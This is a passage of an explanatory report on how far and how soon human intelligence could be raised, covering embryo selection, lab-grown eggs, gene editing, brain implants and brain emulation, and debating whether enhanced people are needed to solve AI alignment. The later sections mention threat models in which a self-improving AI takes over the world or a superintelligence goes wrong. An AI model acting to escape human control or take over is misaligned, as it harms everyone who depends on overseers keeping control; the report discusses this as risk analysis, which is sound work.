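Ordinary employment and growth figures in 2028 would do very little to settle when superintelligence will arrive, because both Narayanan and many people with short timelines expect them. Those with short timelines think AI will surpass the best human minds before most companies have reorganised. A stall in AI progress would also prove nothing about the technology if governments had deliberately slowed its development. If Byrnes is right, a stall in language models would make the date of superintelligence harder to predict, but not necessarily later.

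## How much could human intelligence be raised, and by when?

Genetic methods could in theory produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today. The most powerful of them need laboratory techniques that don't yet work in humans, and the children would then take about twenty years to grow up. Embryo selection, the only genetic method already on sale, adds a few IQ points at best. Methods that act on adults would avoid the wait, but so far they have mainly restored abilities that people had lost.

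IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 15 points would take an average person past about 84% of the population.

### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and implants one of the resulting embryos. It can first take a few cells from each embryo, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. One copy of a variant that affects height, for example, adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). Parents who want a more intelligent child can choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

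Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain is

gain = *i* × *r* × *σ*

Here *i* is how far the best of *n* embryos exceeds the average, in standard deviations, and it depends only on *n*. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between the score and an embryo's true genetic potential, and *σ* is the genetic spread among siblings in IQ points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on their results, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos and simulated ten million couples. The best of ten embryos exceeds the average by 1.54 standard deviations, so selecting with a perfect genetic score would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 IQ points. No score is perfect, and with an accuracy of 0.4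 the gain falls to 4.6 points.

| Embryos | *i* | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with an accuracy of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from 10 to 100 raises the gain by less than two-thirds.

### What companies offer

Several American companies now sell embryo scores for intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for disease, height, longevity and IQ. A competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced a new model in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points.

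That figure is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, as Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains. Parents who didn't use the score would get an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one. Nucleus's own technical paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, where it explained about 19% of the differences in ability between them. The square root of 0.19 gives a correlation of 0.44. Because the test compared scores with siblings' actual ability and not only its genetic part, the right spread to use is the full one. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, that spread is 10.6 points, and the formula gives

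1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6 ≈ 7.2 points

So the company's 7 points follow from its 19%.

The right way to test a polygenic score for embryo selection is to compare siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how some early scores picked up signs of a well-off family or ethnic group along with the effects of genes, and those signs don't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. Turley (2021) adds that embryos from one couple differ less than embryos from different couples, which leaves less variation to select from.

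Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that a 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of only about 3 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 2.5 from choosing among five. The same formula implies that the scores of that time explained 3% or 4% of the differences between siblings. That share has since grown about fivefold, but the gain has only slightly more than doubled because it rises with the square root of the share.

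*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing among ten embryos with a perfect score built from common genetic variants would add only about 9 IQ points. Nucleus says that its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. The gain is proportional to the square root of that share, so Nucleus's score would add about 79% of the 9 points, or about 7. If Nucleus is right, better scores of this kind can add only another two points.

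Sceptics and enthusiasts also arrive at similar numbers. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 post by two enthusiasts who write as GeneSmith and kman, also gives about 6. The sceptic considers 6 points small because the same person's scores on two tests taken a month apart differ by 8 on average.

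The chosen child may also turn out less intelligent than the parents hoped, because most of the differences between siblings remain unexplained. With a correlation of 0.44, roughly one in four top-scoring embryos would grow into someone with a lower IQ than the average of the ten. In September the National Advertising Division, an advertising watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately predict which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection is reasonable, but selection could still produce an average gain of several points across many families.

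In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further and concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. One reason for caution is that, as Porneso notes, scores from European data predict less well for people with African, Asian or mixed ancestry. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry.

### What IVF patients would get

Most patients have fewer than ten usable embryos, typically about five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of real patients. With the best score of 2016, worth about 3 points in the ideal case of ten embryos, the gain would have been only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The gain rises in proportion to the score's accuracy, so a score worth 7 points in the ideal case would have given roughly 0.9 and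 1.6 points.

Younger couples who don't need IVF could do better, but they would still have to go through it. Nucleus charges $9,999 for its screening, while City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the whole process of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000.

Even the full 7 points would add few exceptional researchers unless very many parents took part. Ten thousand children chosen this way from average families would include about 57 with IQs above 145, instead of about 14. The United States already has around 450,000 people at that level. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected embryo selection alone to have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years.

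The first children whose parents chose them as embryos using polygenic scores are now about six, and City News Service reports that there were hundreds of these children by 2025. The oldest will turn 20 in 2040. But their parents used the weak scores of the time, often to avoid disease rather than to raise intelligence, so any effect on their IQs will be too small to notice.

### Eggs grown from stem cells

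A supply of hundreds of eggs would remove the main limit on selection. A laboratory could produce them by turning a person's skin or blood cells into stem cells, which can multiply without limit, and growing those into eggs. GeneSmith and kman estimate that selection using today's scores would add 10.5 points with 100 embryos and 11.5 with 200.

Researchers have been able to do this in mice since 2016, when a Japanese team bred healthy pups from eggs it had grown from stem cells. Doing it with human cells is harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and got them to discard half their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. Most of the resulting embryos stopped growing within days, and they had abnormal chromosomes. The technique uses up one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would help some infertile people but not provide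 hundreds of eggs. The company Conception is trying to make eggs from blood cells, which could provide them in large numbers, but City News Service describes that work as early research.

One obstacle is that a healthy child needs more than a correct DNA sequence. Eggs and sperm also carry chemical marks that determine which genes are active in the embryo. An egg with the wrong marks may lead to a miscarriage or a sick child, and sequencing the embryo would not reveal the fault. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering, treats getting these marks right as a central problem in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*.

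The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites Metaculus users' median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from a lab-grown egg or sperm. A child born that year would turn 20 in 2053.

Choosing before fertilisation could be even more effective, because genetic differences partly cancel out when two parents' chromosomes combine. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting individual sperm, eggs or chromosomes could add about 30 IQ points in combination with embryo selection. But reading a sperm's DNA currently destroys the sperm, and nobody knows how to assemble chosen chromosomes in a human egg.

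### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom also described a much more powerful method, iterated embryo selection, which runs through several generations without anyone being born. It has four steps:

1. Sequence a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and grow these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
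4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then implant an embryo.

Choosing the best of ten embryos adds 4.6 points when the score's accuracy is 0.4. If every round added that much, ten rounds would add 46 points and take about five years. The true total could be well above or below that. Embryos from many unrelated donors vary more than siblings do, so the first rounds would add more. Later rounds would add less, because less variation remains and the score becomes less accurate as the embryos grow less like the people whose DNA was used to develop it.

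*New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that iterated selection might be the only enhancement method besides brain emulation that is powerful enough to change humanity's odds of getting safe AI first. MIRI has worried about superintelligence since long before today's AI.

Iterated selection needs everything that lab-grown eggs need, plus sperm grown the same way, and every step has to work reliably ten times in a row. Any damage from one round would pass to all later rounds. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of $1 million to $100 million for the first optimised embryos, though the developer could spread that cost over many children.

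The parents would have to accept a child who is hardly related to them. To avoid inbreeding, the developer needs either many donors or a lot of selection against harmful recessive genes, and a child who descends from many donors has little DNA from any one couple. A final cross with the couple's own cells would make the child more closely related to them but undo much of the gain. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, only 13% to 28% of people approved of even ordinary genetic testing of embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and became much more popular afterwards.

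Nobody knows what happens to people far outside the range of the data. Polygenic scores are calculated by adding up the effects of variants, as if each variant's effect stayed the same however many others a person has. This works well for ordinary people. But a genome whose variants add up to 60 points above average might not produce an IQ of 160, and it might cause health problems not seen in any existing population.

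If laboratories could begin the first round in 2033 and took five years to complete ten, the children would be born in about 2039 and turn 20 in about 2059. A cautious regulator would probably want to see how the first children from lab-grown eggs developed before allowing this, which would push the date into the 2060s.

### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among the combinations that chance provides, whereas editing changes an embryo's DNA directly. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, using CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. He went to prison for three years. Newer tools are more precise. Base editing changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands, and prime editing can insert a short new sequence.

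No company has reported editing an embryo to raise intelligence. The companies working on embryo editing in 2026 are trying to repair single mutations that cause serious diseases. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how scientists at Origin Genomics in New York take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools can safely correct a defect. Origin Genomics lists its main technical problems as inaccurate edits, changes in the wrong part of the genome, and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit.

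Raising intelligence through editing is far harder than correcting a single mutation because each variant has such a small effect. Suppose that a correct edit adds a fifth of an IQ point. A hundred edits would then add 20 points, but only if every edit changed a variant that affects intelligence. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant can predict intelligence just because it sits near another one that affects it. Such a variant is still useful for choosing an embryo, but editing it would not raise intelligence. If only a quarter of the edited variants affected intelligence, the same hundred edits would add 5 points.

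The risk would not shrink in the same way. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, an embryo would have only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred edits without serious harm (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Some of the useful variants may also have drawbacks, since natural selection has had a very long time to spread any that raised intelligence without them. Bostrom has suggested "spell-checking" embryos instead, by removing the rare harmful mutations that everybody carries. Hardly anyone else has the same mutations, which makes them safe to remove but also hard to identify, because there are few people to study.

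A laboratory could reduce the risk by editing stem cells instead of embryos. It would make a few edits, grow many copies of the cells, sequence them, discard any with errors and repeat. It would then have to turn the finished cells into eggs or sperm. Iterated selection also depends on this last step, which is not yet possible, so progress on lab-grown eggs would help both it and large-scale editing.

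US law forbids using edited embryos to make babies, and Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. Origin hopes its data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. R. Alta Charo, a law professor, worries that clinics in countries with looser rules will offer the procedure first.

The field is also small and unstable. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026) ("The commercialisation of embryo gene editing has not stopped"), which relays a *Financial Times* report, says that two American startups closed within a year, Bootstrap Bio because it ran out of money and Manhattan Genomics after a dispute between its founders. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. A third, Preventive, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and Nucleus is paying for academic research on editing.

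Many of the people involved are interested in more than disease. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley where about 100 scientists, investors and parents discussed changing embryos, partly to make people smarter. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the startups' real business was improving babies. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, denies this.

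If Congress lifted the ban and researchers learned to make a hundred safe edits by 2035, the first people with those edits would reach adulthood in about 2056. Both assumptions currently look optimistic.

### Copying or writing a genome

Cloning could raise intelligence without anyone needing to know which genes affect it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that a clone of one of the most intelligent people alive would score 45 to 60 IQ points above average. The clone would not fully match the original, whose ability also owed something to luck and upbringing. Cloning works in other mammals, but researchers have hardly studied it in humans, and many countries ban human cloning. The same analysis predicts that nobody will use it on any significant scale.

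Writing an entire human genome from scratch could in theory give the largest gain of any genetic method, because the designer could choose the version of every variant believed to be best. According to the analysis, this would take more than 15 years, and the first genome might cost $1 billion. Errors in the synthesised DNA would be as dangerous as errors in editing, and the designer would still rely on scores that nobody has tested that far outside the normal range.

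### The twenty-year delay

A child conceived in the spring of 2027 would be born around the start of 2028 and turn 20 in 2048. Few people do important research at 20. If the child finished a doctorate at 27, that would be in 2055. Even if the child started university at 14 or 15, as some very gifted children do, they would not begin research before the mid-2040s.

AI may shorten the laboratory stages of the more powerful methods, but it can't make children grow up faster. So the earliest date for every genetic method is about 20 years after the children are born, and each year of delay in developing lab-grown eggs or safe editing pushes that date back by a year.

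The same delay slows learning from mistakes. IQ in the first few years of life predicts adult IQ poorly, so a developer would have only a rough idea of whether its method had worked until the first children were well into school. Some side effects might not appear until adulthood. If the developer waited until 2048 to study its first adults and then improved its method, the next group would turn 20 in about 2070.

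### Gene editing in adults

Editing an adult's brain cells would avoid the wait. GeneSmith and kman have also argued for this in a post listed on LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification* page, though in the title they say only that it "may be possible". Doctors already use gene editing in living patients to restore lost function. In 2025, an American team designed a base editor for one baby with a severe metabolic disease. The treatment had to correct one letter of DNA in the liver, which injected drugs reach easily.

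Raising a healthy adult's intelligence would take many gene edits in a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is forming, and changing those in an adult would do nothing. If a set of edits would add 20 IQ points in an embryo, but the treatment reached only a third of an adult's neurons and made half of the edits in each, the adult would gain about 3 points, assuming the gain is proportional to the number of edits made. If half of the edited genes mattered only during development, the gain would be under 2 points. The patient would have taken a serious risk with a healthy brain for a gain smaller than the margin of error of an IQ test.

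Adult editing could still work. Better delivery could raise the first two fractions a good deal, and animal experiments could show fairly quickly how much the genes still matter in an adult brain. But nobody has demonstrated any gain in human intelligence this way, so there is no basis for forecasting a date.

Ordinary measures can help adults, or at least today's children once they grow up, but they too mostly prevent losses. *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes estimates of 3 to 4 IQ points from treating iodine deficiency and about 5 from the fall in lead exposure among American teenagers after the late 1970s. A child who already has enough iodine and little lead exposure gains nothing more from these measures. According to the same discussion, Gwern Branwen, a writer who studies cognitive drugs, would not be surprised if the supplement creatine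 gave normal people an extra 3 points, which is about the most optimistic claim made for any existing pill.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, usually through implanted electrodes. A program learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements or sounds. Patients who can't move or speak have used such implants to control robot arms, write and hold conversations. A related kind of implant relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

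Even a perfect speech implant would only give a healthy person another way to talk, so the recent successes with these implants are not steps towards superhuman ability. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempted speech into words at 62 and 78 words a minute, a great improvement for the patients but only about half the speed of normal conversation. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported up to 97% accuracy for a man with motor neurone disease.

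*SRG 4* summarises why Bostrom thought brain implants were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. The surgery is risky. An implant would have to be very good to move information in and out of the brain better than eyes, ears and hands do. The slow part is usually understanding the information, and a faster connection would not speed that up. One person also could not simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

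These arguments are more than a decade old, but improving the electrodes doesn't address them. They apply less to an implant that did some of the thinking itself, for instance by greatly increasing how much a person can hold in mind at once. Building one would require knowing how the brain represents half-finished thoughts, which is more a neuroscience problem than an engineering one. People can also already get help with thinking from AI on a screen, without surgery.

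### Whole brain emulation

An emulation would copy a particular person's brain into a computer. Researchers would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them at high magnification and trace every neuron and connection. They would then work out how strong each connection is and how each type of neuron behaves, and run the resulting model. Making the first emulations would probably destroy the original brains.

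Emulating someone does not by itself make them more intelligent, but it lets them get more done, because the emulation can be run faster or copied. An emulated scientist running at ten times human speed would do a decade's work in a year, and a hundred copies could study a hundred problems at once.

The first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a roundworm. Diagrams of a fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons, and an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000, followed in 2023 and 2024. The largest complete diagram therefore grew 460-fold in 38 years, doubling about every four years. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the adult fly's, so at that rate a human diagram would arrive after 2100. However, these few diagrams don't establish a reliable trend, and progress will probably be much faster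 because software now does most of the tracing that people once did by hand.

A diagram is also far from enough to build an emulation. For decades after biologists mapped the roundworm's nervous system, nobody could simulate all of its behavior, partly because the images do not show how strong each connection is or how that strength changes when the animal learns. Those changes matter because an emulated scientist who couldn't form new memories would be of little use in research.

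Forecasts vary accordingly. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls the figures in the summary table "made-up numbers". In the comments, one reader thought the overview was too pessimistic about emulation and cited the prediction market Manifold, where the odds of it by 2039 were 48%. Another replied that Manifold is a poor guide to anything more than a year away, because its users have strong reasons to bet on questions that settle sooner. That seems right, and 48% looks high, since emulation does not yet fully work even for a worm.

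### Gains and dates

The dates below assume that each method's technical and legal obstacles are overcome about as early as one could reasonably hope. For genetic methods, the date is the year the first children would turn 20.

| Method | Possible gain | State in 2026 | Earliest adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among about ten embryos | 5–7 IQ points; 1–2 for many IVF patients | On sale | 2048 |
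| Choosing among 100–200 embryos from lab-grown eggs | 10–12 points | Works in mice, not in humans | 2053 |
| Iterated embryo selection | Perhaps 45 points or more | Untried in humans; needs lab-grown eggs and sperm | About 2059 |
| Embryo editing for intelligence | Perhaps 5–20 points per hundred edits | Laboratory work on single mutations; US bans pregnancies | About 2056 |
| Cloning | 45–60 points above average | Widely banned; no known human clone | About 20 years after the first birth |
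| Writing a whole genome | Possibly the largest | Far too costly and error-prone | 2050s or much later |
| Gene editing in adults | Unknown, perhaps a few points | A proposal | No basis for a date |
| Brain-computer interfaces | None shown above normal ability | Restore speech and movement | No basis for a date |
| Whole brain emulation | More speed and more copies | Wiring diagram of a fly's brain | Late 2030s on optimistic forecasts; possibly after 2100 |

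## Should humans be enhanced before superintelligence is built?

Some researchers think nobody alive can make superintelligence safe, and that its development should therefore wait until there are more intelligent people who can. If superintelligence arrives by about 2030, those people will come too late unless governments halt AI development for decades. Research on enhancement may still be worth funding in case superintelligence arrives later, though enhanced people might also build it sooner.

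### The argument

Benson-Tilsen came to this view after trying to solve the problem himself. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he spent seven years at MIRI working on how to stop AI from eventually destroying humanity. He concluded that he wasn't smart enough, and he now thinks nobody is. The argument has four steps:

1. Alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue goals that are good for people, may be too hard for today's researchers.
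2. A serious mistake with the first superintelligence could be permanent.
3. Much more intelligent people would have a better chance of solving alignment, and they would still have human motives.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence until such people have had time to work on it.

In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment quickly to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in 15 years. But his own seven years of failure to solve it are weak evidence that nobody can. AI has also recently solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for more than a century, so enhanced humans aren't the only possible source of help. However, a computer could check those proofs, and nobody knows how to check a proposed solution to alignment in the same way, so researchers who asked an AI for one would have to trust the AI before they had shown it was safe.

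The second step explains why intelligence would matter so much. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen points out that people trying only to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure. People trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt, so they have to understand the problem in advance. This may be too pessimistic, because researchers also learn from the misbehavior of weaker AIs. How much that helps depends on whether a superintelligence would go wrong in similar ways.

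### How Yudkowsky's view changed

In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky favored building AI over enhancing humans. He agreed that starting with a kind human has a great advantage, because humans already have the complicated moral instincts that programmers would somehow have to give an AI. But he argued that the brain did not evolve to be modified, and that even a small chemical imbalance can cause serious mental illness. A greatly enhanced person might not stay sane, and an insane one might be able to build a dangerous AI. He thought engineers could, in principle, design an AI to remain stable while it improved itself.

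Yudkowsky's main objection was timing. To copy a person's brain into a computer and improve it, researchers would need more computing power than the brain has and a detailed understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. Anyone who had both could probably have built an AI already. He compared the project to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when it would be easier to build the aircraft.

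He also saw little use in modest gains. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would give humanity no new ability, and finding an extremely intelligent living person to work on the problem would be quicker. He therefore refused to leave AI safety to future enhanced people, a plan that would fail disastrously if AI came first.

Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known supporters of enhancement. He discussed it in an interview with Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, and he and Nate Soares support it in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* argues that enhanced humans could no more compete with a superintelligence than a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology could have competed with a Model T. Yudkowsky and Soares still want humanity to pursue enhancement,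 because more intelligent people might find a way out of the danger, but they stress that it is no substitute for halting AI research.

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive before powerful human enhancement, and he still does. He used to take this as a reason to work directly on safe AI, and now takes it as a reason to stop AI first. He seems to have changed his mind because he no longer expects anyone to make AI safe in time.

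### Who would be ready in time?

Alexander gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2045. By that estimate, a child conceived in 2027 has less than a 25% chance of reaching research age before AGI arrives, unless something slows AI.

The table extends Alexander's forecast by assuming that the chance that AGI has not arrived keeps halving every 11 years, as it does between 2034 and 2045. The last column uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 expert panel, with linear interpolation between the dates the panel gave.

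| People | Year | Chance AGI has not arrived (Alexander) | Chance AGI has not arrived (expert panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as embryos in 2027, aged 20 | 2048 | 21% | 64% |
| The same people with doctorates | 2055 | 13% | 53% |
| First born from iterated selection, aged 20 | 2059 | 10% | 48% |
| The same people with doctorates | 2066 | 7% | 40% |

Superintelligence may take a few years longer than AGI. With a gap of four years, Alexander's median, the first two figures in his column would rise to about 27% and 17%.

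The children in the first two rows would gain about seven IQ points at best, far too little to change what humanity can do. The methods that might produce people more capable than anyone alive are in the last two rows, and even those dates assume the laboratory work goes well. One reader's comment on Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* puts large gains about 50 years away. The reader expects regulators to want a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tries bigger changes.

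Some people conclude from odds like Alexander's that enhancement will come too late to matter, so today's researchers should concentrate on making AI safe. Others conclude that governments must halt AI to allow time for enhancement. A halt that began in 2028 would have to last 38 years for the people in the bottom row to earn their doctorates. Both sides can accept the same dates and still disagree about whether today's researchers could solve alignment. If they could, such a long wait would gain little.

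A method that worked on adults would avoid the twenty-year wait. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without that, he expects adult methods to take decades as well. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people already alive, but someone testing a treatment on adult brains might wait a year for each result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but researchers have no good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people.

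### What a late arrival is worth

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. He argues for working on it anyway because AGI might come later. Suppose that enhanced people will end the danger from AI in 50 years, and that extra funding could bring this forward to 40. The funding then saves the world if AGI would otherwise have arrived between those two dates. If *h* is the chance of AGI in any year, given that it has not arrived before, the probability of this is

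(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

The *FAQ* calculates this for yearly chances of 5% and 10%. The table adds a higher yearly chance and a forecast in which half the probability falls within the next four years, with a 5% chance each year after that.

| Chance of AGI | Median wait | No AGI after 40 years | Benefit of acting 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% each year | 14 years | 13% | 5.2 percentage points |
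| 10% each year | 7 years | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% each year | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 50% within four years, then 5% each year | 4 years | 8% | 3.2 |

The forecast in the bottom row has an earlier median than a steady 10% chance of AGI each year, but the benefit is three times as large. The benefit depends on the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after 40 years, and the median is a poor guide to that. The bottom row is also the most realistic of the three short timelines, because growth in computing power will probably slow after 2028, which should lower the yearly chance of AGI.

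These benefits are upper limits because they assume that AGI would otherwise kill everyone and that enhanced people would certainly prevent it. If each of those outcomes were only 50% likely, the benefit in the bottom row would fall to 0.8 percentage points, but reducing the risk of human extinction by that much would still be worth a great deal of money.

A pause in AI development makes enhancement more valuable because superintelligence is then more likely to arrive late enough for enhancement to help. Benson-Tilsen considers a pause the top priority but asks what people would do with it, since most of the danger would return when it ended. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, having it ready a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

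A reply to the post *Broad timelines* argues that most people should still plan for short timelines. Its reasons are that if AGI comes soon, the world will look much as it does today, which makes planning easier, and the danger will probably be greater. Benson-Tilsen answers that hardly anyone works on enhancement. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the third trying to speed up enhancement. This is a good argument for having a small field of enhancement research, but not for moving most AI safety researchers into genetics.

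### Can anyone be confident of an early date?

All of this depends on a reasonable chance that AI arrives late. Benson-Tilsen thinks it makes little sense to be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years. He uses "AGI" to mean something closer to superintelligence, an AI that improves itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards.

He attributes most of AI's recent gains to copying. Models learned from enormous amounts of text in which people had already done the thinking, so they are good at roughly what people have written a lot about. They still need far more examples than people do and are worse at forming useful new concepts. He also doubts that AI's help with programming will speed up the most important research, because that research isn't limited by a shortage of code.

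In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a child who mostly works out the idea of a chair independently and then attaches the word to it. Evolution found the methods behind this kind of learning through an immense search, and Benson-Tilsen sees little evidence that AI developers have found many of them.

Demski, who gave about even odds of rapidly self-improving AI by 2029, replied that developers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A model that only imitates people is limited by what people can write. Training on human ratings raised that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raised it again. Researchers can also fail as often as they like while fixing AI's weaknesses one at a time, and they only need to make it good enough to take over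 the work of improving AI.

Demski's own forecast has not been stable. It has been decades after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years after conversations with Kokotajlo.

Events since that debate have supported Demski in mathematics. Demski complained at the time that models made basic logical errors when trying to prove new theorems. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that lets a computer check every step. Benson-Tilsen's doubts have held up better on research judgement, since people at OpenAI still supplied most of the key ideas behind its newest models this autumn.

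Benson-Tilsen only needs to show that there is a modest chance of a late arrival. Alexander's forecast implies about a two-thirds chance of AGI by 2041, which is within the range Benson-Tilsen considers reasonable. Toby Ord, who studies existential risk at Oxford, also told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The evidence from Anthropic has since made that less likely, but it covers only one company and is of little use for predicting the 2040s.

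### Would enhanced people build AI sooner?

More intelligent people might use their talents to build AI. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), lists enhancement as a way to prepare for superintelligence, because it would help people learn to control one. The map also lists enhancement as a danger, because it is itself a path to superintelligence.

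Enhancing humans would not help if it sped up alignment and AI research equally. Suppose that at today's pace, alignment would take 40 more years and superintelligence 20. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 20 years and superintelligence 10, so unsafe AI would still come first, and sooner. To finish first, alignment research would need a speedup more than twice as large as AI research's.

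In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to fear that human enhancement would help alignment research less than AI development. AI developers can run many experiments at once, and one good idea quickly leads to others. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments and often have to understand all the earlier failures before making progress. Moderately gifted people can therefore speed up AI, while alignment may benefit mainly from the extremely gifted. Regulation would gain least, since officials mostly need time and persuasion rather than brilliant new ideas.

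He worries most about theoretical research that could lead to new kinds of AI. This research depends on difficult ideas, so gifted people would speed it up greatly. It also doesn't need huge data centers, which makes it hard for governments to detect.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his replies, one of which is a test that Bostrom proposed for arguments against enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence happened to be the safest. But Benson-Tilsen admits in the second essay that today's level is special in that laws and institutions have adapted to it, and a sudden change in either direction could disrupt them.

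He also hopes that AI developers would see the danger and stop if they were more intelligent. If many people who were obviously more capable than the developers agreed that AGI was too dangerous to build, their warnings would be harder to dismiss. And if human geniuses were already curing diseases and creating wealth, there would be less reason to take the risk.

The evidence for this hope is poor. One reader notes that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Benson-Tilsen himself observes that warnings about AI have not stopped talented people from joining the companies that build it. Much more intelligent people might behave differently, but no one has been able to observe such people.

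Enhancing humans is much safer alongside a halt on AI than as a substitute for one, because the effect of enhancement depends on why superintelligence is late. If superintelligence still doesn't exist in 2055 because researchers lack some essential idea, a generation of exceptional scientists might find that idea for AI developers. Under a government halt, the same scientists could work on alignment while the law held developers back.

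### Learning too much about the brain

Some enhancement research could speed up AI before it enhances anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that if scientists began to decode how the brain stores thoughts and experiences, AI developers might use the half-finished results first. Benson-Tilsen warned in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) that tinkering with brain emulations would bring AGI substantially closer. This is a serious concern if Byrnes is right that brain-like AI is the most dangerous kind.

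Embryo selection carries little of this risk, because a company can use a polygenic score without knowing what any of the genes behind it do in the brain. Whole brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces that assist with thinking would require an understanding of the brain that AI developers could use. Iterated embryo selection is therefore the safer choice among the methods powerful enough to matter, although it is slow.

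### Intelligence without wisdom

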